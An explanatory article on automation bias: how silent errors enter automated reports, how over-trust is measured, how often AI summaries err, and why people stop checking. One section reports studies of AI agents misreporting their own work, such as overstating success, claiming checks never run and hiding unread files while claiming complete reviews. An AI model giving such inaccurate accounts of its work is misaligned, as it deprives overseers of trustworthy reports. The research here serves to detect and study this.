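# Automation bias in routine reports and briefings, and how errors in automated outputs are caught

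## What automated reports are and what it means to over-trust them

An automated report is a document, display or message that software compiles from other data, on a schedule or on request, for people to act on. Stock lists, bank statements, hospital dashboards and military situation reports are examples, as are the many summaries and briefings that AI now drafts. Most such reports are right most of the time, which is why organisations use them. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over other available information, including information that contradicts it. This causes harm when the output is wrong. In spring 2026, for example, the US military made plans to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false, AI-assisted intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons, according to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false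 intelligence report* (2026).

### The path of one report

An invented but ordinary case shows where errors enter an automated report and who can see them. A bus company has twelve depots, and its software sends out a stock summary at six every morning. The summary gives the number of spare parts at each depot and lists any shortages.

The figures come from the Northgate depot, where a storekeeper scans brake kits in when they arrive and out when a mechanic takes them. If the storekeeper scans a box of twenty in twice, the record will later show 24 kits when the shelf holds 4. At this source stage, anyone can find the mistake by checking the shelf.

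In the next step, extraction, a program copies every depot's records into a central database at two in the morning. The storekeeper never sees the copy. If the program skips a depot and leaves the previous day's rows in place, the database holds stale data instead of current data: records that were once correct but no longer match what is on the shelf. The engineer who maintains the program could notice, but only by reading the log or looking at the dates on the rows.

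Another program then joins the stock records to a register of the parts that each bus needs, matching them by part number. Suppose the storekeeper at the Eastfield depot types the part number for brake kits with a hyphen, but the register lists it without one. The row has no match, so the program drops it. An analyst can detect the loss by counting rows before and after the join, but it isn't visible from the joined table alone, which still lists Eastfield's tyres and filters and doesn't show that the brake kits are missing.

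At the calculation stage, the software adds up the rows and colours a depot green if it holds more than ten of a part. A language model may then turn the table into a sentence, such as "brake stocks are adequate across the network". To find an error at this point, someone has to check the sentence against the table and the rule for colouring depots. At the formatting stage, the software rounds the figures and adds a date at the top, usually the date it made the page rather than the date someone counted the stock. A reader of the finished page can catch an absurd figure, such as a negative stock, but a count of 24 brake kits looks normal even if it is wrong.

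The page goes to sixty people. The manager at Northgate might know that 24 is wrong, but few of the others could. A regional manager pastes the figure into a weekly briefing without the rest of its row or the link to its source. Finally, the operations director reads the briefing and orders Northgate to send fifteen kits to another depot. The storekeeper can still stop the transfer by contradicting head office.

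The storekeeper knows what is on the shelf, but the director has authority over it. To check an output against its source, the storekeeper only has to take a short walk, while the director has to make a round of phone calls. Even people who notice a discrepancy may defer to the system. *In AI we trust — too much* (Axios, 2019) describes a pharmacist who picked a similarly named drug from a computer list. A nurse noticed but assumed that the electronic record was correct, and gave the patient the wrong medicine.

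### Bias, complacency and two kinds of error

The term "automation bias" comes from research on aircraft cockpits. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, in research for NASA, studied how people's attention changes when a computer takes over part of the monitoring, and they gave the effect this name. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. For example, a pilot might read the computer's message about the instruments instead of checking the instruments themselves.

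A commission error is acting on an automated output that is wrong, as when the director orders fifteen kits out of a depot that has four. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not report it. For example, Eastfield is down to its last two brake kits, but the shortage list leaves them out, so nobody orders more.

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often than its real error rate warrants. When the stock summary was new, the director rang two depots every Monday to compare figures. After a year of matching answers, the director stopped calling, although the software had become no more reliable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, notes that researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias separately. It also reports that people check less when manual tasks compete with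 the automated one for their attention. A complacent reader can go unharmed for a long time, since skipping a check does harm only when the report is wrong.

Automation bias, in the strict sense, requires a second source of information. It occurs if the Northgate storekeeper has already written to say that the shelf is nearly empty, and the director still goes by the 24 in the briefing. Definitions of the commission error differ on whether a second source is needed. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research programme, reserves the term for people who follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite contrary signs. Goddard's 2012 doctoral thesis on computer-aided prescribing counts any case in which a person wrongly follows incorrect advice. A director who follows a wrong figure with no source except the briefing has made a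 commission error in Goddard's wider sense, but it is hard to call that a bias, because the director had no other source to favour. To demonstrate bias, a researcher has to know what the person would have done without the output.

### How researchers measure the bias

The standard way to measure over-trust is to have a person answer a question alone, then answer it again after seeing the automated output. Researchers count the cases in which a wrong output changed a right answer to a wrong one, which medical researchers call negative consultations.

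Goddard gave 26 British general practitioners 20 simulated prescribing cases each, with computer advice that was wrong 30% of the time. The doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2% of the 520 cases. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in front of them. The experts switched from right to wrong at a rate of about 7%, and the paper cites a range of 6 to 11% from earlier medical studies.

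Such percentages look small partly because of what they are percentages of. In Goddard's study only about 156 of the 520 cases came with wrong advice, and the doctors' unaided answers were right about half the time. That leaves perhaps 79 cases in which the harmful switch could happen at all. It happened in about 27, roughly a third. (The estimate assumes that the doctors did as well on those cases as on the others, which is reasonable, since Goddard assigned the wrong advice at random.)

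*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts a scheme that sorts cases in which a person and a machine disagree into four outcomes.

| First answer | Automated output | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance, the switch that counts as automation bias |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Justified self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Justified reliance on the output |
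| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |

When a person's first answer agrees with the output, we cannot tell whether they used the output or simply thought the same.

Omission errors need a different study design, because a missing warning gives people no answer to switch to. Skitka put 80 students through a simulated flying task with 100 events that needed a response. Half of them had a monitoring aid that prompted them to respond, but it gave no prompt for six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it, so the events were evidently easy to catch for people who knew they had to look. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and the gauges could not. This figure has no comparison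 group, because without an aid there is no wrong instruction to follow. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* avoids this problem by counting all prescribing errors with and without computer alerts. Correct alerts reduced errors by 58.8%, and incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%.

Where the answer is a quantity, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the output. The usual formula is the weight of advice:

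W = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. If the director guesses that Northgate has 10 kits, reads that it has 24 and settles on 17, then W = 7/14 = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. W is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.3 for advice in general, and 0.54 for general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk. W measures only how much the advice influenced the person, and whether that influence did harm depends on whether the advice was right.

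All of this is hard to apply to routine reports. The director doesn't write down a guess before opening the stock summary, so there is no first answer to compare. In an office, evidence of bias has to come from an accident or from a planted error, a mistake that someone inserts to see whether reviewers notice it.

### Why a routine report is not like an alarm

An alarm interrupts people, so someone goes to look and soon finds out if it was false. After enough false alarms, people learn to distrust them, sometimes too much. Axios recounts that in 2010, operators of an American pipeline repeatedly ignored critical alarms after a run of false ones, and nearly a million gallons of crude oil poured into wetlands and rivers in Michigan. Readers don't discover a wrong line in the stock summary as long as no one acts on it, because no one drives to Northgate to inspect the shelf. Even if one line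 in fifty is wrong, a reader may never have seen the report fail.

A recommendation like those in Goddard's experiment accompanies a decision, because the doctor has a patient to treat and knows that the computer is offering advice. The stock summary arrives every morning, but on most mornings no decision depends on it, so no particular morning seems the right one to check it. Most of its readers work far from the shelves, and they also copy its figures into other documents. Once the figure of 24 has passed from the summary into the weekly briefing and then into a board paper, the same number appears in all three documents, and a conscientious reader who compares them will mistake the repetition for confirmation.

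AI-written prose may increase over-trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the content deserves, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

### Justified reliance, and the opposite fault

Relying on an imperfect system is often the right choice. Skitka's students responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events with the aid and 83.68 without it. Goddard's doctors went from 50.4% to 58.3% correct, because the advice improved the answer in 13.1% of cases and made it worse in 5.2%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes good reliance as calibrated, meaning that trust matches the automation's reliability in the given situation.

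For a report, ordinary expected-cost reasoning gives a rough test of when to check. Let p be the chance that a line is wrong, d the detection rate of the check (the share of the errors present that it finds), L the loss from acting on a wrong line, and c the verification cost. The check pays when

p × d × L > c

If a line in the report has a 2% chance of being wrong (p), a check has a 90% chance of catching the error (d), and a bus off the road loses £2,000, then checking the line saves £36 on average, which is more than a phone call costs. The call isn't worth making for a box of light bulbs. On this view, over-trust means skipping checks that were worth making. A director who skips a check that wasn't worth making has not over-trusted the report, even if the line turns out to be wrong. Readers of routine reports seldom know p and have little chance to learn it.

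A low opinion of the system doesn't prevent over-reliance either. The students in Skitka's experiment put the aid's reliability at about 81% when it was really 94%, and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Trust is an attitude, and people can act on a system's output without it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A director can doubt the stock summary and still use it at seven in the morning because there is nothing else to go on.

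The opposite fault is ignoring automation that is right. The human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called it disuse in 1997. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) uses the term algorithm aversion for distrust that persists despite evidence that the algorithm outperforms people. If the summary had correctly listed Eastfield as short of brake kits, a manager who remembered a wrong figure from last winter might have ordered none.

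*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a far more serious case from 1988. The air-defence system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified a climbing civilian airliner, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. The crew were under extreme stress and seem not to have taken in what the system showed, so they failed to use correct automation more than they disliked it.

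Under-reliance may well be more common than over-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, cites a systematic review that reached this conclusion, and in its own data people missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI and let it mislead them in 1.7%. The pattern may not hold for scheduled reports, because their readers usually have no answer of their own to prefer. Under-reliance still matters when judging a reviewer. Someone who rejected every line of the stock summary would catch 100% of the errors but be no use to the company, which is why *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* requires measuring both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

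## How automated reports go wrong without showing it

When the bus company's stock summary fails to arrive at six, someone rings the IT desk by seven. A silent failure, which leaves the output looking normal and raises no alarm, is worse. The summary arrives on time and in its usual form, but with a wrong number in it. Data problems tend to cause silent failures, according to *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023), a paper on programs that process data on a schedule. When blank values multiply or a unit of measurement changes, later programs keep running and produce wrong results without an error message. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) adds that the visible symptom usually appears several steps after the cause. The person who notices an odd number is therefore often far removed from the person who could explain it.

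### Faults in the data

A feed can stop while its last value stays on display. Programmers usually have a screen keep the latest value until the next one comes. This is sensible for the few minutes between updates, but the old value also stays up when no update ever comes. If Northgate's scanner loses its connection on Monday, Friday's page will show Monday's 24 brake kits under Friday's date. The figure is stale but still falls in the usual range. A freshness check, an automatic test that the newest data are recent enough, exposes the fault by comparing the time of the last reading with the present time, provided that the system records the time of each reading with the figure.

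Records can also go missing as they move between systems. A file format may limit the number of rows, or a web service may return only the first hundred results unless the program requests the rest. A row limit kept thousands of positive COVID-19 tests out of England's daily figures in 2020. Like Eastfield's missing brake kits, the lost records leave no trace in the finished list, so someone has to compare the number sent with the number received.

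The join in the stock summary dropped a row, but a join can also multiply rows. Suppose an analyst adds suppliers' names to the stock table, and two firms supply brake kits. Each depot's brake-kit row appears twice, once for each firm, and Northgate's 24 kits are counted as 48. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026) calls this a grain inconsistency, an unintended change in the data's level of detail, and notes that it surfaces only after people have used the result. Counting rows before and after the join also exposes this error.

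Units and identifiers can be wrong even when the number of rows hasn't changed. If a depot starts counting in boxes of four, it will report 6 where it used to report 24, and both are plausible stock figures. Comparing the figure with last week's or with the stock on the shelf catches this error. A wrong identifier may go unnoticed in a comparison with last week, because one mistyped digit can turn a part number into that of another real part, and the figure is then correct but for the wrong part. *RITE* (2026), a test of AI shopping agents that receive wrong data from their tools, puts near-duplicates in a separate category from stale values and shifted numbers. To find a near-duplicate, someone has to look up the identifier in the register that issued it.

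Many programs count an empty cell as 0 when they add up values, and some write the 0 back into the table. Because zero is a possible stock level, a depot that sent no figure then looks the same as one with no brake kits. To catch the error, someone has to compare the depots that reported with a list of those that should have, and that list has to come from outside the report. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) observes that detecting errors often depends on outside information of this sort, which may be incomplete or out of date.

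A correction may reach one system and not another. Suppose the Northgate storekeeper finds the double scan and changes 24 to 4 in the depot's records. The purchasing department keeps its own copy, and its nightly update picks up new rows but ignores changes to old ones. Purchasing still sees 24, while the storekeeper sees 4 and thinks the error is fixed. Both copies have the same number of rows, so a row count doesn't reveal the difference. Finding it requires a reconciliation, which compares the department's figures with an independent count from the source.

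### Ten clinics, two of them missing

Stale figures and false zeros are especially hard to spot in a total because the correct figures hide them. In this invented example, ten clinics send a health authority a weekly count of patients with stomach infections, and the authority investigates when the total rises by more than 10%. Last week the total was 500, including 20 cases from Ashby and 15 from Brook, two small clinics. This week the other eight clinics' combined count rises from 465 to 480, and nothing arrives from Ashby or Brook. Both towns have contaminated water, and the true counts there are 90 and 60.

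| How the software treats the gap | Ashby | Brook | Total on the page | Change from last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-forward (repeats the last value) | 20 | 15 | 515 | +3.0% |
| Zero-fill (enters 0) | 0 | 0 | 480 | −4.0% |
| Explicit gap (marks the missing figures) | no report | no report | 480, from 8 of 10 clinics | +3.2% for those eight |
| True counts, which the authority never sees | 90 | 60 | 630 | +26.0% |

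The reader sees a slight rise under carry-forward and a slight fall under zero-fill. Changes this small happen most weeks, and neither triggers an investigation, although the true rise is well over the threshold.

A reader who checks the rows as well as the total has a better chance of catching the error. Two zeros from clinics that normally see fifteen or twenty cases look odd, and a repeated value is a less obvious clue. If cases arrive at random around a steady weekly average (a Poisson distribution), a clinic that averages 20 cases will repeat its previous figure exactly about one week in sixteen. Ashby and Brook would both repeat theirs in only about one week in 200. But the reader would need last week's rows to notice the repeats.

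With the gap marked, the authority knows which two clinics to ring, though the report still doesn't reveal the outbreak. The average per reporting clinic can also mislead. It rises from 50 to 60, mostly because two of the smallest clinics are missing from the calculation. The remaining eight averaged 58 last week, so their average has barely changed. Software that marks gaps also has to compare the same clinics from week to week.

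A language model given the carry-forward table will write that infections were stable across all ten clinics. The sentence matches the table, so comparing the two reveals no error.

### Faults that AI-written text adds

AI-written text can also go wrong when its data are right. Every summary leaves things out, so a missing item doesn't look like a fault. A model may omit the one test result that should change a patient's treatment, or state a rule without the condition attached to it. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 assessment of chatbots by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, included questions on which the UK's four nations have different rules. Several chatbots gave a single answer, as if one nation's rule applied everywhere.

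When automated meeting notes leave out a caveat, it is often a speaker's hesitation. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) classified 1,049 errors that three OpenAI models made as meeting assistants. The largest category, at 27.3%, was confident paraphrases of ambiguous remarks. Another 13.4% of the errors presented a decision as more final than it was.

To find what a summary omits, a reader has to go through the source, which is the work the summary should save. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians who reviewed text without its source document caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions researchers had planted.

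Language models invent facts because they produce likely text, and a likely but false detail reads the same as a true one. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. Two of them wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone calls. On one call the clinician said that an examination wasn't possible, but the note still had an examination section describing the rash. The scribes had turned the patient's history into something a later doctor would take for direct observation. In another case, similar to the lost stock correction, a clinician explicitly retracted a treatment, and two of the products recorded it as given. Both errors can be found by checking the transcript, but a doctor who reads the note months later may not have it.

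Invented references look normal because they have the form of real ones. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes sources that don't exist from real sources that don't support the claim. A reader can discover that a source doesn't exist by opening the link, but has to search the page to discover that a real source lacks the claim.

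The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, found unsupported claims when they tested AI assistants on news questions. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that the AI search engine Perplexity answered a question about a strike in Birmingham with a section headed "Key Quotes". One quotation, attributed to the city council, did not appear in the source Perplexity cited for it. The study also found outdated information in fluent prose. In late May 2025, weeks after the election of Leo XIV, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, even though Copilot's answer included the date of his death.

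### Reports of work that an agent did not do

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running programs and editing files, and it usually finishes by reporting on its own work. It generates this report like any other text, so nothing guarantees that the report matches what the agent did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, analysed 339 claims that agents had made to programmers and withdrawn when challenged. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success, though sometimes it had also done genuine work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a new version was running and healthy, but it had relied on a health check of the previous version, so this was also a case of stale data.

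Other reports describe work that was never done. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an AI-written research report that claimed to include an extra check on its results, a catalogue of 30 passages from one historical text and 14 from another. The agent's code contained no such catalogue. An AI grader that didn't compare the report with the code gave the report full marks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that AI judges took confident closing messages as evidence that tasks were complete. On one set of tasks, agents read an app's data, changed nothing, and then announced that they had finished.

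To expose an agent's false claim about its own actions, someone has to compare its report with the log of those actions or with the state of the files afterwards. Users may make that comparison late. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified failures that users had described and found that 10.3% of them involved agents misreporting their own actions. One user discovered only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged.

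The reason agents overclaim is unsettled. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026) suggest that training rewards a convincing report without reliably telling it apart from finished work, but they did not test this explanation.

### How often AI-written reports contain errors

For the EBU study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages, in late May and early June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). The 45% therefore includes many answers with no significant accuracy issue. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, with significant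 sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, against 24% or fewer for each of the others. The assistants also had to find their own material, which is probably harder than summarising a supplied document.

Tests on supplied documents have produced much lower error rates, but the rates depend heavily on the test. The software company Vectara (2025) ranks language models by how often their summaries contain claims that the source doesn't support. In August 2025 it listed OpenAI's o3-mini-high at 0.8%. The same model's rate was 12.52% on FaithJudge, a harder test, according to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). FaithJudge gives its AI judge examples of errors that people have marked in other models' responses to the same articles. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes the test, found that with these examples the judge agreed with people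 more closely than earlier automatic methods did.

Fox and colleagues measured how much the error rate depends on the standard for counting an error. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the three scribes, mostly in August 2026, and had an AI model look for errors in the 565 resulting notes. Two models then tried to refute each suspected error that seemed important. When these models were given a strict instruction to refute wherever a refutation was defensible, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one error. In a sample of the notes, changing only that instruction to a lenient one raised the share of suspected errors that survived from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of sampled notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard.

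The strict figure contains few false alarms. A physician on the research team and an outside clinician, who didn't know which items had passed, upheld 32 of the 33 findings they reviewed. But the figure probably misses real errors, because the physician judged all nine of the rejected candidates reviewed in the same sitting to be genuine.

Omissions are even harder to count. In *OmitEHR* (2026), a detection tool listed ten likely omissions from each of 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, and two clinicians reviewed the summaries and the lists. In 24 of the 25 summaries, both clinicians confirmed at least one omission as clinically meaningful. But of the 250 candidates, both clinicians confirmed 71, and only one clinician confirmed another 70. If two clinicians disagree this often about what a summary should contain, no single omission rate will satisfy everyone.

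Unsupported additions are also common. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) generated 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unsupported claims were the main failing of all three models. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports results for research reports with citations on two sets of 100 tasks. On the 2025 set, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On the 2026 set, which came from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

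Agents' reports on their own work also have high error rates. Yang and colleagues checked 435 such reports from real programming sessions against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Smyth and colleagues asked agents running on twelve models to review folders of files, and recorded which files they read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed in its report to have done a complete review or didn't mention the unread files, so about 55% of all runs ended with a misleading report.

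The researchers made the tasks demanding because smaller folders didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the figure doesn't apply to easy jobs. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file.

### Why fewer errors are not easier to see

Some of these results no longer describe current models. In the BBC's part of the EBU study, significant issues fell from 51% of 362 answers in December 2024 to 37% of 237 answers about six months later, though the comparison is rough. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in the EBU study and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the study's percentages describe the products of mid-2025. Vectara's older list had become too easy, with several models below 1%, and Vectara replaced it with a larger and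 harder test. Full Fact found in 2026 that chatbots answered many of its 22 questions accurately but still sometimes presented outdated information as current.

Progress is less clear for unsupported additions. Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, compared 340 summaries of 114 meetings by three OpenAI models. The newest, GPT-5.1, left out the least, but the models did not differ significantly in accuracy, and the older GPT-4.1-mini had the highest average. (AI models also wrote most of the reference answers, so the comparison is more informative than the scores themselves.)

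*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that, when writing code, the five models tested invented 3.63% to 5.02% of the software package names they mentioned, compared with 3.59% for the best model of 2024. Smyth and colleagues found that when an agent had left files unread, the more capable models in a family were about as likely as the weaker ones to hide it.

Even where the error rate falls, the first errors to disappear are likely to be those that developers and users can see, such as garbled sentences, impossible dates and dead links. The remaining errors look like the correct text around them.

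Some visible failures have disappeared without any gain in accuracy. The assistants refused to answer 3% of questions in the BBC's first round of tests, but only 0.5% in the EBU study. The EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that chatbots' non-response rate on news topics fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, while false answers became more common. A refusal, like the explicit gap in the clinic table, tells the reader that something is missing. When an assistant guesses instead, the reader can't tell the guess from a well-supported answer.

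A lower error rate also gives readers less practice at catching errors. Someone who reads one report every working day will receive a wrong one about every two weeks if 10% are wrong, but only about once a year if 0.5% are. Suppose readers catch half of the wrong reports when 100 in 1,000 are wrong, but only one in ten when 10 in 1,000 are. The number they miss falls from 50 to 9, but the chance that they miss any given wrong report rises from 50% to 90%.

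## Theories of why people stop checking

Lack of practice is one reason readers miss rare errors, but it doesn't explain why many stop looking. Other explanations concern the limits of attention, the effort of checking and the way organisations pass information upwards. These explanations lead to different predictions about who will miss an error and to different remedies.

### Monitoring as an impossible task

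*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes plants in which a computer keeps temperatures and pressures steady while a human operator watches for trouble. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, including noticing when the computer fails. Bainbridge argued that nobody can do this reliably, because experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. The classic remedy was to make operators log the readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

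Attention alone wouldn't be enough to catch errors. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than a person, often by weighing more information at greater speed. The operator can't follow its decisions in real time, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A director reads the stock summary in the same way, and 24 brake kits looks acceptable. The skill needed to judge the results also fades. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run the process by hand, and that their successors would never learn how it behaved. At the bus company, a director who used to manage a depot might find 24 kits suspicious, but one who has only ever read the summary would have nothing to compare the number with.

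If Bainbridge is right, telling readers to be careful will do little. The people who watch over the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they learn least from their ordinary work. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", as a report does when it marks a figure as missing.

The half-hour limit matters less for a report that takes five minutes to read. People who monitor machines also do not always trust them too much. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a commentary on Bainbridge's paper, objects that specialists tend to treat human variability as a liability, although few of their safeguards would work without it. A storekeeper who rings head office to query a transfer is departing from routine in a useful way.

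### Attention and habit

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, traced complacency and automation bias largely to how people divide their attention. Suppose the operations director has to deal with the stock summary, forty emails and a shortage of drivers before eight. The summary has been right for months and the shortage is urgent, so the director skims the summary. The director sees no harm from this, either because the summary was right or because nobody traced the resulting trouble back to it, and skimming becomes a habit. On a day when the summary is wrong, the director may not open the storekeeper's note that contradicts it, or may read the note without taking it in.

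If people stop checking because other tasks compete for their time, they should miss more errors on busy days and fewer when the report is their only task. Experts should miss errors too, since knowing the subject doesn't give them more time to check.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* shows that learning alone could produce the habit of not checking. Its simulated network, which changes with experience, reproduces both the decline in monitoring and the effect of periodically returning control to the person. The network can't be lazy or overconfident, so monitoring can decline without either fault.

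Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that "complacency", which suggests a fault of character, is often the wrong explanation. In their view, how people use a computer's help depends on the case, their skills and the tool's design. A manager who knows tyres might question a tyre count but accept the brake-kit count on the next line. If so, a single measure of someone's trust in the summary won't predict which errors they catch.

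### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Some people do look for errors and still miss them. Psychologists have studied this failure in visual search, where a person looks for a target among other objects, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% in the original experiments raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%.

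*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards. Breast screening finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. That paper also distinguishes screening from Bainbridge's task, in which an operator can miss a brief signal by looking away. A radiologist's image, like a page of a report, stays in view until the reader moves on.

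When targets are rare, people might miss a larger share of them because they have become worse at recognising them, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the demand for more evidence explains the effect. This demand rose by about 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, while the ability to recognise targets didn't reliably change. Professionals and novices didn't differ reliably. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

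Demanding more evidence can be sensible. In signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such decisions, a person who wants to keep the cost of mistakes down should report a target when the evidence favours one by a ratio of more than

(1 − p) / p × F / M

Here p is the share of images with a target, F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a miss. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 1 when 50% of images have a target and 99 when 1% do. But if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold at 1% is 1 again. A higher threshold is therefore a mistake only if the person setting it has neglected the harm from a miss.

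Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, doubt that thresholds are the main cause. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T on either 10% or 50% of the screens. They followed a quarter of the screens with a question about whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of the target added little to their predictions. They don't attribute the whole effect to mind wandering, and their task was much simpler than reading an X-ray or a report.

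Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. If targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Readers of reports seldom get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate how much a diligent checker would miss. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people count more things as targets when targets become rarer, which in an office would mean querying lines that are fine. But people in all of these experiments had to give an answer every time, whereas a reader can close a report without searching it.

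### When a check is worth its cost

Readers may also stop because checking seems a poor use of their time. Stein's *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay composed partly with AI tools, describes this as an efficient response to mental effort, since checking an AI's answer can take longer than producing it. More precisely, a check is worthwhile under the expected-cost rule when p × d × L > c. Suppose that 1% of lines are wrong (p), a check finds half of the errors (d), a wrong line costs £2,000 (L) and a check costs £5 (c). The expected saving is 0.01 × 0.5 × £2,000 = £10 per line, which exceeds the £5 cost, so the check is worthwhile.

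The reader doesn't know the true error rate, p, and has to estimate it from the errors that come to light. If only one error in five comes to light, p seems to be 0.002 instead of 0.01. A check then seems to save £2 for £5 of effort, so a reader who applies the rule correctly will stop checking. But in 1,000 lines, ten are wrong. Checking every line costs £5,000 and misses five errors, which cost another £10,000, for a total of £15,000. Checking none costs £20,000, so stopping costs the company an extra £5,000.

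The check is worth making only when p is above 0.005, so this reader has to hear about more than half of the errors to keep checking. A reader who stops checking is less likely to hear about that many, because checks are one way errors are found. Some readers will also be misled by chance, since about 37% would see no errors in their first hundred lines even if every error became known.

So far, the same person has paid for the check (c) and borne the loss from an error (L), which is rarely true in an organisation. The director spends the morning on the phone checking, but it is passengers who wait for the bus that has no brakes. If only a tenth of the loss falls on the director, a check costs the director £5 and saves them £1. The director then has good reason to skip it, even if everyone knows the true error rate and skipping it is bad for the company.

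Checking can also do harm, when a checker overrides an output that was right. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots launching from an aircraft carrier. The US Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick, because the computer sets the aircraft's angle for the launch and manual corrections make a crash more likely. To allow for this, the rule needs another term:

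p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

where f is the chance that the checker rejects a correct line and M is the cost of doing so. If the checker in the £10 example wrongly rejects 3% of correct lines, at £200 each, the right-hand side comes to nearly £11 and the check no longer pays. The pilots still have orders to monitor the launch closely, which is the kind of watching that Bainbridge thought people do badly.

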